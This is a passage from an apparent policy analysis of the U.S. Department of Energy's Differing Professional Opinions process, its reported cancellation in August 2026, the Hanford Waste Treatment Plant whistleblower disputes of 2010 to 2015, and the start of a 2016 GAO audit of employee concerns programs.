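If that failed, she wrote to the DPO manager for her part of the department, or sent her filing through the Employee Concerns Program. DOE asked her eight questions:

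1. What is the issue?
2. What should DOE do about it?
3. What could happen if nothing changes?
4. Which technical experts should review it?
5. What should the reviewers read?
6. What has she already tried, and how did it turn out?
7. Does the issue involve the weapons agency's facilities or others, and are they nuclear?
8. Who is she, where does she work, and how can DOE reach her?

This required much more than the ECP does. Submitters had to recommend an action, though someone who can see that a calculation is wrong may not know how to redesign the ventilation. They also had to supply the supporting documents or identify them well enough for DOE to obtain them easily, which is harder for a subcontractor's employee who has seen only part of the file.

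The DPO manager had 10 working days to screen the filing. If it involved imminent danger, the manager had to send the information to line management immediately and carry on screening in the meantime. Otherwise the manager checked that the filing was complete and that none of the exclusions applied. DOE excluded:

- administrative matters, such as procedures for reviewing and commenting on documents;
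- personnel matters, such as ratings and work assignments;
- contract matters, such as fees and schedules, unless they related to a technical safety issue;
- collective bargaining, and anything that belonged in a grievance or personnel appeal;
- fraud, waste and abuse, which went to the Inspector General;
- anonymous filings and requests for confidentiality;
- issues the DPO process had already dealt with, unless there was significant new information.

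Some of these exclusions are sensible, but the one for review procedures could block a complaint about a real hazard. If the engineer thought DOE gave its reviewers too little time to catch errors like the one in her calculation, the DPO manager would probably have rejected that complaint as administrative, though she could still have challenged the calculation itself. When only part of a filing qualified, the manager had to accept that part and explain why the rest was out of scope.

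After a DPO was accepted, the DPO manager sent a copy to the DOE line manager responsible for the disputed position and asked for the reasons and documents behind it. Because DPOs could not be filed confidentially, that line manager normally learned the filer's name within about two weeks of filing. DOE prohibited retaliation against people who filed or supported a DPO, but it did not try to hide their identities.

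If the DPO manager found a filing incomplete or out of scope, the manager returned it to the employee with reasons and the process ended. She could add missing information and resubmit, which restarted the deadlines. But DOE allowed appeals only against final decisions, so she could not appeal a ruling that her whole concern was out of scope. This gave the manager more power than anyone else over borderline concerns.

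### From the panel to the repair

Once the DPO manager accepted a DPO, an Under Secretary assigned a Final Decision Manager, who had to be either a Secretarial Officer (the head of one of the department's main offices) or a manager who held DOE's senior qualification in technical safety. The DPO manager then appointed the panel after consulting the Final Decision Manager.

The panel had to include at least one person who knew the technical subject and, where practicable, one of the submitter's nominees. This was an improvement on the 2006 rules, which only required DOE to consider the submitter's suggestions. Panel members could ask for documents and technical help, and hold any interviews they thought necessary.

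But DOE gave the submitter no right to see or answer the line manager's reply. This could matter a lot in a technical dispute. If the manager defended the fans with a newer gas estimate, the engineer might be the only person who knew why the estimate was wrong. In the 2016 reprisal decision, DOE's hearings office did require an ECP to give a complainant a similar chance to respond. A good panel would probably let the submitter see and answer the reply anyway, but the order left that decision to the panel.

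The panel sent the Final Decision Manager a written report with its recommendations and any dissenting opinions. The Final Decision Manager then sent the submitter a decision and the reasons for it, with copies to her management, the panel members and anyone who had to act on the decision. DOE did not require anyone to send her the panel's report, so she might never have seen a panelist's dissent in her favor.

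Under the 2011 order, the Final Decision Manager needed the Under Secretary's agreement to decide against the panel's recommendation. Any action also needed the agreement of the Secretarial Officer with authority to carry it out. If, for example, the panel recommended larger fans and the Final Decision Manager accepted this, but the head of the cleanup program objected that a redesign would delay the plant, the Under Secretary would settle the dispute. The program could therefore delay a remedy and argue against it, but could not veto it if the Under Secretary sided with the panel.

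DOE's rules for following up were fairly strong. The Final Decision Manager had to make sure that each action had someone responsible for it and was entered in a local tracking system with a completion date. The DPO manager tracked it until it was finished, and the contractor had to report on its part when asked. If a date slipped, the submitter and the Under Secretary were entitled to an explanation and a new date. By contrast, the 1999 guide for concerns offices let an office close a case once someone had agreed to fix the problem.

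One clause weakened this a little. It required officials setting completion dates to consider the priority of the office's other work as well as the safety significance and age of the issue, so a busy office could presumably give itself a long time.

The submitter could withdraw at any point before the decision. DOE could continue with the issue outside the DPO process, without its deadlines. If DOE dropped the issue, the DPO manager had to put a memorandum in the file explaining why. This requirement is a useful protection because an employee may withdraw a correct objection out of fear.

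### Eighteen weeks, or thirty-four

The table adds up the longest time that each step could take without an extension.

| Step | Limit in working days | Latest day, counted from filing |
|---|---|---|
| DPO manager screens the filing | 10 from filing | 10 |
| Under Secretary assigns the Final Decision Manager | 15 from acceptance | 25 |
| DPO manager appoints the panel | 25 from acceptance | 35 |
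| Panel reports | 65 from acceptance | 75 |
| Final Decision Manager decides | 15 from the report | 90 |
| Submitter asks for a meeting | 10 from the decision | 100 |
| Final Decision Manager meets her | 15 from her request | 115 |
| Submitter appeals | 35 from the decision | 125 |
| Under Secretary decides the appeal | 45 from receiving it | 170 |

A decision could therefore take 10 + 65 + 15 = 90 working days, or about 18 weeks. An appeal could add 35 + 45 = 80, making 170 working days, or about 34 weeks, ignoring holidays. The 2006 schedule had allowed about 12 weeks for a decision, so DOE had lengthened that stage by half. The 90-day schedule was still shorter than the NRC's current goal of 135 business days.

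If DOE took the full time allowed to appoint the panel, the panel had only 40 of the 65 working days, or eight weeks, to read the safety analysis, interview people and write a report. That is tight for specialists who presumably also have other jobs.

DOE allowed the DPO manager to extend any step before the final decision. The DPO manager had to approve a new schedule and send it to the submitter, the panel, the Final Decision Manager and the line manager whose position was in dispute. But the submitter did not have to agree, and DOE set no maximum for extensions, so the 90 days were closer to a target than a limit. The Final Decision Manager could also shorten the panel's schedule in an urgent case.

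Appeals followed a fixed schedule. Before appealing, a submitter had to request a meeting with the Final Decision Manager, who could change the decision afterwards. If both used all the time allowed for the meeting, the submitter had 10 working days left to write the appeal. The appeal could be short, since DOE asked only for the tracking number and an explanation of why the decision still did not protect people or the environment.

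The DPO manager had to send a reminder email to anyone who fell five working days behind a deadline, presumably including an Under Secretary several levels above the manager. If an official missed a deadline, neither side won by default.

Meanwhile, work on the fans could continue. As under the 2006 manual, senior officials had a duty to stop unsafe work, but filing a DPO did not stop work automatically. That duty might be enough at an operating plant where gas was building up. But when a plant was still under construction, the danger could be years away, and 34 weeks might be long enough to install the equipment she was objecting to, which would give the project a stronger reason to keep it.

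### Who could judge the case

DOE barred three groups from the panel, with no exception for convenience: anyone with authority over the submitter, anyone who had directly taken part in formulating the disputed requirement or direction, and anyone with a direct personal or financial interest in the outcome. The order did not specifically bar someone who worked for the manager the submitter was challenging. Such a person could serve on the panel if he had played no part in the decision, then return to working for that manager.

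The protections depended heavily on the panel's size. A DOE employee had to chair every panel, so the only member of a one-person panel was always a DOE employee. That left no place for a nominee from outside the department and nobody to write a dissent. A larger panel that included one of the submitter's nominees would have been much more independent, but DOE left the choice to the DPO manager.

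If DOE appointed an expert from outside the department, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which sets rules for outside groups that advise the government, might apply. Full-time employees of the companies that run DOE's sites were exempt. The order therefore made it easier to appoint an engineer from another contractor than a university professor with no ties to DOE. The engineer may well know the plants better, but her employer also depends on the department for work.

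The rule for the Final Decision Manager had two weaknesses. It applied only "where practicable," and it required the person to be either above the manager who made the contested decision or independent of that manager. The manager's own boss could therefore qualify, even if that boss had approved the decision or was responsible for the same schedule.

The Under Secretary's role was probably the most serious problem. The Final Decision Manager could reject the panel's advice only with the Under Secretary's agreement. If the panel sided with the submitter and the manager rejected its advice, the submitter's appeal went to the Under Secretary, who had already approved the rejection. The appeal was thus least independent in the cases where the panel had found the submitter right. The Under Secretary could reconvene the panel or use a new one, but could also decide alone.

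At the weapons sites, the responsible Under Secretary also runs the program as head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In a supplement to the order, NNSA (2012) arranged for its staff to support the Under Secretary and the Final Decision Managers. This may have helped the process run smoothly, but it did not make the appeal any more independent of the program.

Screening was somewhat more independent at first, at least for cleanup sites. *DOE Differing Professional Opinions*, a web page last updated in August 2012, directed DPOs about nuclear facilities in the cleanup program to the chief of nuclear safety in an Under Secretary's office. By December 2025, DOE had assigned them to an official inside the Office of Environmental Management, which runs the cleanup. She was also a chief of nuclear safety and may have been as expert, but she worked for the program whose decisions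 people would be disputing. Reactor research sites already had less separation in 2012, when their DPOs went to a deputy manager in Idaho.

This was still a stronger process than an ordinary complaint to a supervisor. A named senior official had to give written reasons and could not quietly ignore the panel. Such a process can embarrass managers into taking an objection seriously, even when everyone involved works for the same department. It would have been less reliable when the department's leadership wanted a particular answer.

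### An unknown number of cases

It is unclear how many DPOs employees filed under the order, what they were about or how many succeeded. Neither the 2012 nor the 2025 version of DOE's DPO page gives a count or a list of cases. The 2025 version is also unclear about who the manager is for facilities and concerns outside the other categories, because one column lists one official and the next column lists another.

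DOE must have had much of the information. Every filing got a control number, and the DPO managers had to keep the correspondence, any schedule changes and records of follow-up actions. The department's safety office was also supposed to include the DPO process in its periodic assessments. But six managers shared the work in 2025, and DOE did not require them to publish an annual total, although the NRC publishes such figures.

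A total alone would not be enough. Suppose DOE received 20 filings, rejected 12 at screening and sent 8 to panels, and 2 of those 8 led to a change. DOE could accurately report that a quarter of reviewed DPOs succeeded, even though only one filing in ten changed anything. Since nobody could appeal a rejection at screening, the 12 rejected filings might be the most important to examine.

Without figures for each stage, outsiders cannot tell whether people avoided the process, whether DPO managers screened out too much, or whether panels deferred to management. They also cannot tell how often an Under Secretary let a decision depart from the panel's advice, or whether cases really took 18 weeks. Even complete figures would not show whether the decisions were technically right. The case files would show that, but the order had no step for releasing them.

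The lack of figures also makes it difficult to judge the department's decision to drop the order.

### The removal of August 2026

On August 13, 2026, DOE announced new operating directives for its laboratories, plants and sites. Berkeley Lab (2026) reported that the first phase of the initiative, formerly known as Project Velocity, had revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of which were in the laboratory's own contract.

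Five days later, DOE's local site office removed Order 442.2, the DPO order, from the contract for Fermilab, DOE's particle physics laboratory in Illinois. The *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* gives the reason as "Cancelled Directive" and removes three other orders for the same reason. Fermilab's running list of contract requirements marks the DPO order "REMOVED" on August 18 and keeps Order 442.1B, on the Employee Concerns Program.

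DOE stated in a contract with one laboratory that it had cancelled Order 442.2. As recently as 2024, the department listed the order as current and classed it among the safety and health requirements for defense nuclear facilities. The department sometimes announces a cancellation in a short, separate notice, as it did for two unrelated orders in *Cancellation of DOE O 436.1A, Departmental Sustainability* (2025). It is unclear whether it issued such a notice for Order 442.2.

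DOE keeps current orders in its *Directives Library* and old ones in its *Archived Directives Library*. The archive includes both cancelled and replaced directives, so an entry there would not show whether anything had replaced the DPO process.

The effect may differ from site to site because, as the Department of Energy noted in the order, a contractor stays bound until its own contract changes. At Fermilab, DOE and the contractor changed the contract. A contractor elsewhere may still have to tell its employees about the DPO process, give them time to use it and protect them if they do. But the process also needs DOE officials to screen the filing, appoint the panel and decide. If DOE has cancelled its own part, an employee could have a contractual right to spend time on a process that nobody in the department has to run. It is also unclear what happened to any DPOs still under review in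 August.

DOE revised its scientific integrity order in the same round, and that order is the closest thing to a replacement. The Department of Energy's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), approved on August 5, bars officials from suppressing alternative scientific opinions or discouraging people from considering them, and requires officials to help dissenting views circulate. Staff must have "a process for raising and resolving scientific integrity concerns," and a Scientific Integrity Official gives advice or helps the parties.

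However, the new order lacks the panel, deadlines, written decision and appeal that DPO submitters had, and it does not mention DPOs. It may not help with the fans at all. If the engineer's manager listened to her, let her circulate her objection and then kept the calculation, he has not suppressed anything, even if she is right about the gas. Contractor staff are in a still weaker position, because the attachment that binds contractors requires them to follow DOE's scientific integrity policy but does not itself set out a dispute process.

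The department's general reasons for the August changes do not explain why it ended the DPO process in particular. Its *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) described the old requirements as outdated and duplicative and said the reforms would give scientists and engineers more time for their main work. It cited more than thirty years of criticism of the department's complicated rules from Congress, the Government Accountability Office and other reviewers, and promised to preserve strong protections for workers and the public.

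Unlike the DPO process, an ECP office does not have to convene a panel or obtain a decision from a senior official, and employees who were dissatisfied with an ECP answer could previously file a DPO. It can still reasonably be argued that the DPO process duplicated the ECP, because both accept technical safety concerns from the same employees, and having fewer channels could make it easier to know where to go. But ending the process appears to save little. Between cases, it needed little more than an annual notice, a web page and a list of managers. It became expensive only when someone filed, and the money then paid for a technical review. The case for cutting it would be stronger if DOE received dozens of weak filings a year, but the department has not made that case publicly.

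Critics had already attacked a separate set of changes that year. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reported in January that DOE had rewritten more than a dozen orders for a program of experimental commercial reactors and shared them with the companies but not the public. The new versions were more than 750 pages shorter, required fewer records and eliminated at least one key safety role. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until President Trump fired him in 2025, said relaxing standards in secret was a poor way to build public trust. DOE replied that cutting unnecessary regulations would help innovation without jeopardizing safety. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reported that DOE had released the orders by late February.

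The two changes could interact, although those critics were not talking about DPOs and the reactor orders were not part of the August initiative. An employee could use a DPO to challenge an established DOE policy as well as a single engineering decision, so someone working on a DOE project who thought a weaker groundwater rule was dangerous might have had grounds to file one. It is a bad time to lose that option when the department is loosening many rules quickly.

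DOE was more open about the August changes in one respect, because it posted the updated directives when it announced them. But its press release did not identify the directives being changed, as MyChesCo's *Energy Department Cuts Lab Rules in Operations Overhaul* pointed out. ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) gave the total of 58 without mentioning DPOs. DOE may not tell employees about the removal either, since the requirement to notify them about the DPO process every year was part of Order 442.2.

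## The Hanford Waste Treatment Plant dispute, 2010 to 2015

The Waste Treatment Plant at Hanford provides the best public evidence of how DOE's channels work in a hard technical dispute. Several senior engineers and scientists there told their managers that parts of the design might not work safely. Lawsuits, sworn testimony and years of letters between DOE and the DNFSB document what followed in unusual detail.

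### Keeping the sludge moving

Hanford stores about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, many of them old and leaking. DOE hired Bechtel National to design and build a plant that would turn the waste into glass, and Bechtel hired URS as its main subcontractor. Walter Tamosaitis managed research and technology at the plant for URS from 2003 to 2010. In his Senate subcommittee testimony, *Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors*, Tamosaitis (2011) compared the waste to thick ketchup. It behaves like a gel and flows only when pushed hard enough.

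Before the waste becomes glass, it has to pass through large vessels that keep it stirred. Bechtel chose pulse jet mixers to do the stirring. According to *Hanford whistle-blower backed by* (2011), a reposted press report, engineers compared them to turkey basters because each one sucks liquid into a tube and squirts it back out.

If the jets are too weak, heavy particles settle on the bottom. Enough plutonium in one place could start a nuclear chain reaction (a criticality). Radioactive waste also gives off hydrogen, and a thick layer of sludge can trap the gas until there is enough to burn or explode. Settled waste could also plug the pipes. Stronger jets stir better but probably wear out the vessels faster. *Assessment and Design for Erosion From High Level Waste Slurries* (Duncan and Papp, 2009), a paper by two Bechtel engineers, named erosion of the vessel walls under the jets as a principal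 concern.

Most industrial plants could fix such problems after startup, but the Hanford plant has "black cells," sealed rooms that people can't enter once radioactive waste is inside. DOE wanted the equipment in these rooms to last 40 years without maintenance.

### The deadline of June 30, 2010

Outside consultants reviewed the plant's design in 2006 and listed 28 technical issues. By late 2009 the project had closed all of them except mixing. *Inadequate Mixing, Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (Poloski 2009) reported the concerns of the DNFSB's staff that November, and the Board wrote to DOE about them the following January. So Tamosaitis did not discover the mixing problem, and both Bechtel and DOE must have known about it.

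Tamosaitis and Bechtel disagreed about when to declare the problem solved. According to his lawsuit, Tamosaitis wanted until September 2010, while Bechtel wanted to finish by the end of June, when a fee of about $6 million was at stake. In March, by his account, DOE made most of the fee all or nothing. Around the same time, Donald Alexander, a DOE staff scientist, warned that heavy solids could settle in the vessels. Tamosaitis looked into the warning and recommended more tests. Bechtel consulted a national laboratory, which reported in June that no tests were necessary. Tamosaitis says that Bechtel pressed the laboratory for that answer.

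On June 30 a small group of Bechtel and DOE managers and technical staff reviewed the case for closure. Only Alexander objected. The managers then closed every aspect of mixing except the one he had raised, which shows that an objection in an ordinary meeting could have some effect. They signed the closure in August, and Bechtel received nearly $5 million.

Tamosaitis concedes that "closure" was an administrative term and that much work could remain afterwards. Bechtel estimated that his group still had more than $14 million of work to do. The company could therefore argue that it had met a milestone without abandoning the problem. Tamosaitis answered that a closed issue rarely got attention again, and that Bechtel would be gone before anyone had to operate the plant.

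### Removed within days

Tamosaitis raised his objections as part of his job, which was to find technical problems. He gave URS's top manager at the plant a list of nearly 50 issues, most of them about mixing. One item recommended large-scale tests. He also emailed three outside consultants, hoping they would speak up against closure.

On July 1 Frank Russo, Bechtel's project director, wrote to the URS manager: "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." The manager replied that Tamosaitis would be gone the next day. On July 2 another URS manager took his badge and company phone and had him escorted out. Tamosaitis spent most of the following year in a basement office with two copy machines and little to do.

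That afternoon he called DOE's Employee Concerns Program. This is the first contact with either channel that he mentions, and he called to report his removal, not the mixing problem. When he met the staff later in July, they told him they had never seen such blatant retaliation. But the most senior manager he spoke to there said the case was not one for DOE's program and that he should go outside it, to Tom Carpenter, the advocate who had sat on the Hanford Joint Council. This is Tamosaitis's account, and DOE staff may remember the conversation differently. The advice was probably good for him, but the office had referred a serious case elsewhere without examining it.

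His testimony does not mention a DPO, although his complaint seems to fit the process well. If he or Alexander had filed in late March, the twelve-week schedule of 2006 would have allowed a decision shortly before the June 30 deadline. Signing a DPO would have added little risk for them, since both were already objecting openly. It is unclear whether either considered filing.

On July 16 Tamosaitis wrote to the DNFSB, because it was the only group he could think of that might help. He also filed a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor. DOE's Inspector General opened an inquiry into his removal but dropped it in September because of the Labor complaint. The Department of Labor met with him once and did not decide the case within a year.

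Tamosaitis says that URS and Bechtel gave several explanations over time for removing him, including that his job was ending, that he performed poorly and that his email had upset important customers. In court, his employer, URS, mainly argued that it was not responsible, because its contract required it to remove anyone Bechtel wanted gone. In *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc* (Berzon, 2014), a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, allowed the case to go to trial. The court had to read the evidence in his favor at that stage, so the opinion is not a finding that URS retaliated. *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc* (2015), from the same court, later corrected a passage to make clear that URS had only assumed the point about retaliation.

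URS dismissed him in 2013. He settled in August 2015 with AECOM, which had bought URS, according to AP's *Fired Hanford nuclear whistle-blower who raised safety concerns settles for $4.1 million*. Type Investigations' *Hanford Whistleblower Vindicated, Receives $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015) notes that nobody admitted liability.

### The Board investigates

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board examined whether the plant's culture endangered safety and left the retaliation claim to others. It interviewed 45 witnesses, some under oath in closed hearings, and reviewed more than 30,000 pages. *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*, issued as Recommendation 2011-1 on June 9, 2011, found that a chilled atmosphere existed at the plant and that DOE and contractor managers suppressed technical dissent.

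The Board agreed with the contractors that the project already knew about the technical issues in Tamosaitis's letter and was tracking them. But it thought his abrupt removal had shown everyone else what happened to people who kept raising concerns.

Its evidence of suppression went well beyond his case. One example was deposition velocity, the speed at which radioactive particles in the air settle on the ground. If particles settle slowly, more of them can reach people far away. DOE's calculations used a default value of 1.0 centimeter per second. A Bechtel study of July 2009 found the right value for Hanford was 0.1 to 0.3 centimeters per second, which would raise the estimated harm to the public from an accident. Two senior DOE officials testified that nobody had shared the study with them. DOE learned the same thing more than a year later from a consultant it hired.

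At the Board's public hearing in October 2010, a safety expert declined to defend the default value. Witnesses said senior DOE managers reprimanded the expert afterwards but disagreed about the exact words.

In another case, an August 2010 report found that plutonium particles in the waste could be larger than the 10 microns the safety analysis had assumed. Nobody at the plant acted on the report until February 2011. Staff then concluded that they might no longer be able to rule out a criticality, and the company running Hanford's tanks stopped work on the affected tanks.

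The Board also judged that the ECP at DOE's Office of River Protection, which oversaw the plant, was ineffective. There is less published evidence for this finding. One safety expert testified that employees did not use the program and believed its staff would "bury issues." Tamosaitis's experience fits that testimony, since the office sent him elsewhere, but the Board gave no figures on how many concerns the office received or resolved.

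It asked the Secretary of Energy to do three things:

1. Take control of the effort to repair the plant's safety culture, at the highest level of the department.
2. Find out whether other DOE sites had the same weaknesses.
3. Review Tamosaitis's removal and treatment in a non-adversarial way, including its effect on the plant.

### DOE objects, then agrees

DOE accepted the recommendations within three weeks but disputed much of the reasoning. In *DOE Response to Recommendation 2011-1 of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2011), Secretary Steven Chu wrote that DOE's lawyers had found no evidence that anyone knowingly suppressed a technical report. He thought the Board might have misunderstood some accounts and asked for its full record. The Board kept the record confidential, which may have helped witnesses speak freely but also makes it hard for outsiders to settle the disagreement.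 On the third demand, DOE promised only to cooperate with the Department of Labor's investigation, which never reached a conclusion.

Chu relied heavily on a review that DOE's health and safety office completed in October 2010. The reviewers interviewed more than 250 employees and found the fundamentals of a strong safety culture in place. Most employees did not report a chilled environment or fear retaliation. Some did, and the reviewers wrote that their concerns were "not isolated." The Board pointed out a serious flaw in the method, that managers had escorted employees to their interviews. This may well have made the results look better than they should have, though no one can say by how much.

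Two more reviews followed. On the Secretary's instructions, Bechtel hired a six-person outside team, which wrote *Assessment and Recommendations for Improving the Safety and Quality Culture* (Reyes, Diaz and colleagues, 2011). Tamosaitis objected to contractor-funded reviews because Bechtel picked the participants and set the scope. DOE's second review of its own, the Office of Enforcement and Oversight's *Assessment of the Nuclear Safety Culture and Management of Nuclear Safety Concerns* (2012), was more rigorous. It used an NRC method that combined surveys, focus groups and standardized interviews, and it covered both Bechtel and the DOE office overseeing it. The Board considered the results important enough to ask DOE to revise its plan for carrying out the recommendation.

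DOE also merged the two employee concerns programs at Hanford, appointed ombudsmen at headquarters and added hotlines. About 1,600 people at the plant, including all the senior managers, received training on raising concerns.

The rest of DOE's response took years. The Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2011-1, Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*, a chronology of the correspondence, lists self-assessments at other sites, training material and plans for sustaining improvement. Most of these are evidence that DOE completed a task, but give little indication of whether a frightened engineer would now speak up. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019) reports that the Board closed the recommendation in July 2019 after concluding that DOE had adequately dealt with the underlying causes.

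### Busche, Alexander and Brunson

Donna Busche managed environmental and nuclear safety at the plant for URS. Type Investigations' *Hanford's Toxic Avengers* (2012) reported her claim that Bechtel had been approving poor work since 2010 to meet deadlines that earned it large fees. She sued Bechtel and URS, and ENR's *Second URS Employee Links Firing to Nuclear Site Whistleblowing* reported her saying that they saw her as a "roadblock." URS dismissed her on February 18, 2014. *URS Terminates WTP Safety Manager Who Alleged Retaliation* (Schneider and Nartker, 2014) reported that managers told her the reason was "unprofessional conduct" and that URS largely declined to explain further.

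Two weeks later, the Secretary's office asked the Inspector General to review the dismissal, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Issues Pertaining to the Termination of Ms. Donna Busche* (2014). Nartker (2014) reported in *DOE IG* that by April URS was facing criticism for failing to cooperate. It is unclear whether Busche took her technical concerns to the ECP or filed a DPO.

Alexander apparently did file a differing professional opinion (DPO). Daily Kos' *Hanford's Radwaste Tanks Leaking, Explosive Waste Treament Plant Unsafe, Whistleblowers Vindicated*, a sympathetic blog post, dates it to February 2012. He argued that the steel pipes and vessels would not survive 40 years of abrasive, corrosive waste. This objection was separate from the mixing dispute but related to it, because the jets were a main source of wear. A second Daily Kos post, *DOE Scientist Compares Hanford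 Rad Waste Plant to NASA Challenger Disaster*, credits the DPO with helping to persuade DOE to bring in outside scientists.

If that is right, the DPO process did something useful. But a blog is weak evidence, and if DOE appointed a panel, its findings are not public. The Board's staff had questioned the same wear allowances four months earlier, in *Erosion/Corrosion Wear Allowances, Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (Fox, MacSleyne and Rosen, 2011), so DOE might have hired the scientists even without the DPO.

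On August 23, 2012, Gary Brunson, DOE's engineering director for the plant, sent his superiors a 23-page memo with 34 examples of what he considered bad design work or advice from Bechtel. ENR's *DOE and Bechtel Spar Again Over $12B Nuclear Waste Treatment Plant Design* reports that he called the company "not competent" to act as design authority, the body responsible for the design, and wanted DOE to remove it from that role. In a passage quoted by Exchange Monitor (2014), he wrote that his staff had been finding problems at a nearly constant rate since 2008, which suggested to him that nobody was fixing the causes.

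Bechtel replied that DOE and the company had already largely dealt with his points. In Nuclear Street's *Bechtel Responds to DOE Internal Memo Regarding Safety of Waste Treatment Plant* (2012), Russo said the company respected other opinions and had the expertise to finish the job. Both sides could be partly right, since Bechtel may have dealt with each point while continuing to make new mistakes.

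There is no sign that Brunson used the ECP or filed a DPO. He was senior enough to write directly to the people who could act, and his memo soon became public. Chu planned to visit the plant with a group of experts within weeks. Few employees could expect that response to a memo, and the publicity may have helped prompt it.

### Testing what the project had closed

The project had closed most of the mixing issue in August 2010, but the DNFSB did not consider it solved. In December the DNFSB issued Recommendation 2010-2 on pulse jet mixing, and Tamosaitis said it confirmed all his concerns. The DNFSB read DOE's first reply as rejecting two parts of the recommendation, and the Department of Energy (2011) wrote back in June to dispute this. According to the Department of Energy's *Rec. 2010-2 Pulse Jet Mixing at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*, DOE's plan for carrying out the recommendation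 followed in November, almost eleven months after it was issued.

In the summer of 2012 DOE suspended most work on the building for high-level waste, the most radioactive part of the waste, though crews kept placing concrete and steel. DOE wanted to resolve problems such as mixing, erosion and corrosion first, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *Design Review Finds Vulnerabilities At a Number of Facility Systems*. The Los Angeles Times went further in October 2013, reporting that construction of the plant had stopped and that federal investigators had validated Tamosaitis's concerns. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Company Fires Scientist Who Warned of Hanford Waste Site Problems* (2013) quotes the passage.

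His recommendation for larger tests eventually prevailed. Weapons Complex Monitor's *WTP Pulse Jet Mixing Tests Going Well, Officials Say* (2015) reported encouraging results from half-scale tests, and the plan came to include full-scale tests. For a while the Board worried that settled solids could interfere with the mixers' controls and make them blast air into the vessels, which could damage equipment. In May 2019 the Department of Energy told the Board that Bechtel had finished testing prototype mixers and presented this last concern as resolved.

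The dissenters were right that the project needed more evidence before it declared the mixing problem solved. That doesn't prove the original mixers would have caused an explosion or a criticality. The later tests may even support Bechtel's view that jets could mix the waste adequately.

It is unclear how much the mixing and erosion problems cost. The plant's estimated price had already risen from $4.3 billion in 2001 to $12.3 billion by 2010. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had blamed earlier increases on the contractor's performance, DOE's management and technical difficulties. The dissenters of 2010 can't have caused those increases. The plant was originally due to be completed in 2007, but by 2019 DOE expected to start treating the less radioactive waste by 2023 and the high-level waste by 2036. Those 2019 projections are a poor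 guide to the plant's condition in 2026.

Even so, the three extra months that Tamosaitis wanted in 2010 seem a short delay compared with the almost nine more years of argument and testing that followed. Three months might not have been enough, and he probably underestimated the problem too.

### Which pressure worked

The DNFSB seems to have had the most influence on the mixing decision, although it had no power to give orders. It made a formal recommendation, DOE had to answer it in public, and the Board could keep asking about each commitment until it was satisfied. Its staff had raised the mixing issue eight months before Tamosaitis lost his post, so the Board would probably have pursued it without him. His letter mattered more for the safety culture investigation, which the Board opened because of it.

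Congress and the press made it harder for DOE to delay until the Board gave up. Tamosaitis testified to a Senate subcommittee in December 2011. At a later hearing, published as *Senate Hearing 113-370*, the chair or another speaker raised Busche's dismissal alongside the plant's repeated safety weaknesses. POGO's *Senator Stands Up for Nuclear Whistleblower* describes a letter that Senator Ed Markey sent to the next Energy Secretary defending Tamosaitis. The effect of this attention is hard to separate from the Board's influence, because the two overlapped for years and often drew on the same witnesses.

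The litigation came too late to affect the design, but it gave Tamosaitis's lawyers access to the companies' emails. Without those emails, the public might never have learned why he was removed so quickly.

The internal channels contributed little that anyone can verify. Alexander's objection in the closure meeting kept one issue open, and his DPO may have led to an outside review. The ECP referred Tamosaitis to an advocate. This is partly because people hardly used the channels while the decision was still open, so the case is a weaker test of the DPO process than it first appears. It is stronger evidence that the process failed to attract the people it was meant for. Years after DOE created the process, a senior manager with a qualifying technical dispute and a deadline weeks away emailed consultants instead of using it.

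One dispute can't establish how often this happens. The plant was DOE's largest construction project, with large fees tied to deadlines and an outside board already watching. People also know about the case because it went so badly. If an ECP office had quietly persuaded a contractor to fix a bad calculation, there would be almost no public record of it. Alexander's DPO file would be the most useful missing evidence, since it would show how a panel handled a serious objection at the same plant, under the same pressures.

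## The 2016 audit and the dismissal of a concerns manager

After the events at Hanford, Senators Claire McCaskill, Ed Markey and Ron Wyden asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2014 to examine whether employees at DOE sites could speak up safely. The Miami Herald reported that the review broadened from Hanford to other sites, including Savannah River in South Carolina. At a press conference covered by the Center for Public Integrity, McCaskill said she suspected that contractors suppressed warnings because delays cost them bonuses.

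The audit took two years. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016), numbered GAO-16-618, rests mainly on four kinds of evidence, and each has limits.

| Evidence | Where it came from | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 files of reprisal complaints, fiscal years 2009 to 2014 | The 10 sites with the largest 2013 budgets that had at least one complaint | How complainants fared in DOE's own procedure | How many people stayed silent |
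| Written questions to DOE's ECP managers | The 10 largest sites by 2014 budget | How many concerns the managers received and sent elsewhere | Whether employees got correct answers |
| Interviews with ECP staff of DOE and 10 contractors | Hanford, Los Alamos and Savannah River | That interference and fear existed in particular places | How common they were |
| DOE and contractor reviews of safety culture | Hanford and 11 other sites | Whether the data supported the conclusions | What people who did not respond thought |

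GAO warned that neither the files nor the managers' answers could be generalized to all of DOE. Another problem was that one contractor brought an outside lawyer to every meeting, including the one with its ECP manager, and the lawyer sometimes answered for the person GAO was questioning.

The 87 files mostly bear on legal remedies, but one shows that an employee can be right about a safety concern and still lose a retaliation case. The employee said that a contractor had let people change classified nuclear weapons drawings without an approved change notice. DOE's hearings office dismissed his retaliation case, holding that his allegations did not support a plausible claim. The Inspector General later confirmed that he was right about the drawings.

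GAO described the DPO process in an appendix but did not evaluate it. It also did not check whether ECP offices had reached the right technical answers.

### Surveys about fear

After the DNFSB's recommendation on Hanford, DOE looked for the same weaknesses elsewhere. Its independent oversight office surveyed staff at five sites with help from outside experts, and GAO thought the method was generally sound. At four of the sites, 60 to 70% of the contractor employees who responded agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation for raising concerns. At the fifth, a construction project at Los Alamos, the figures for three contractors ranged from 65 to 78%. Some of the remaining third or so may just have been unsure, although the Center for Public Integrity described them as disputing the statement.

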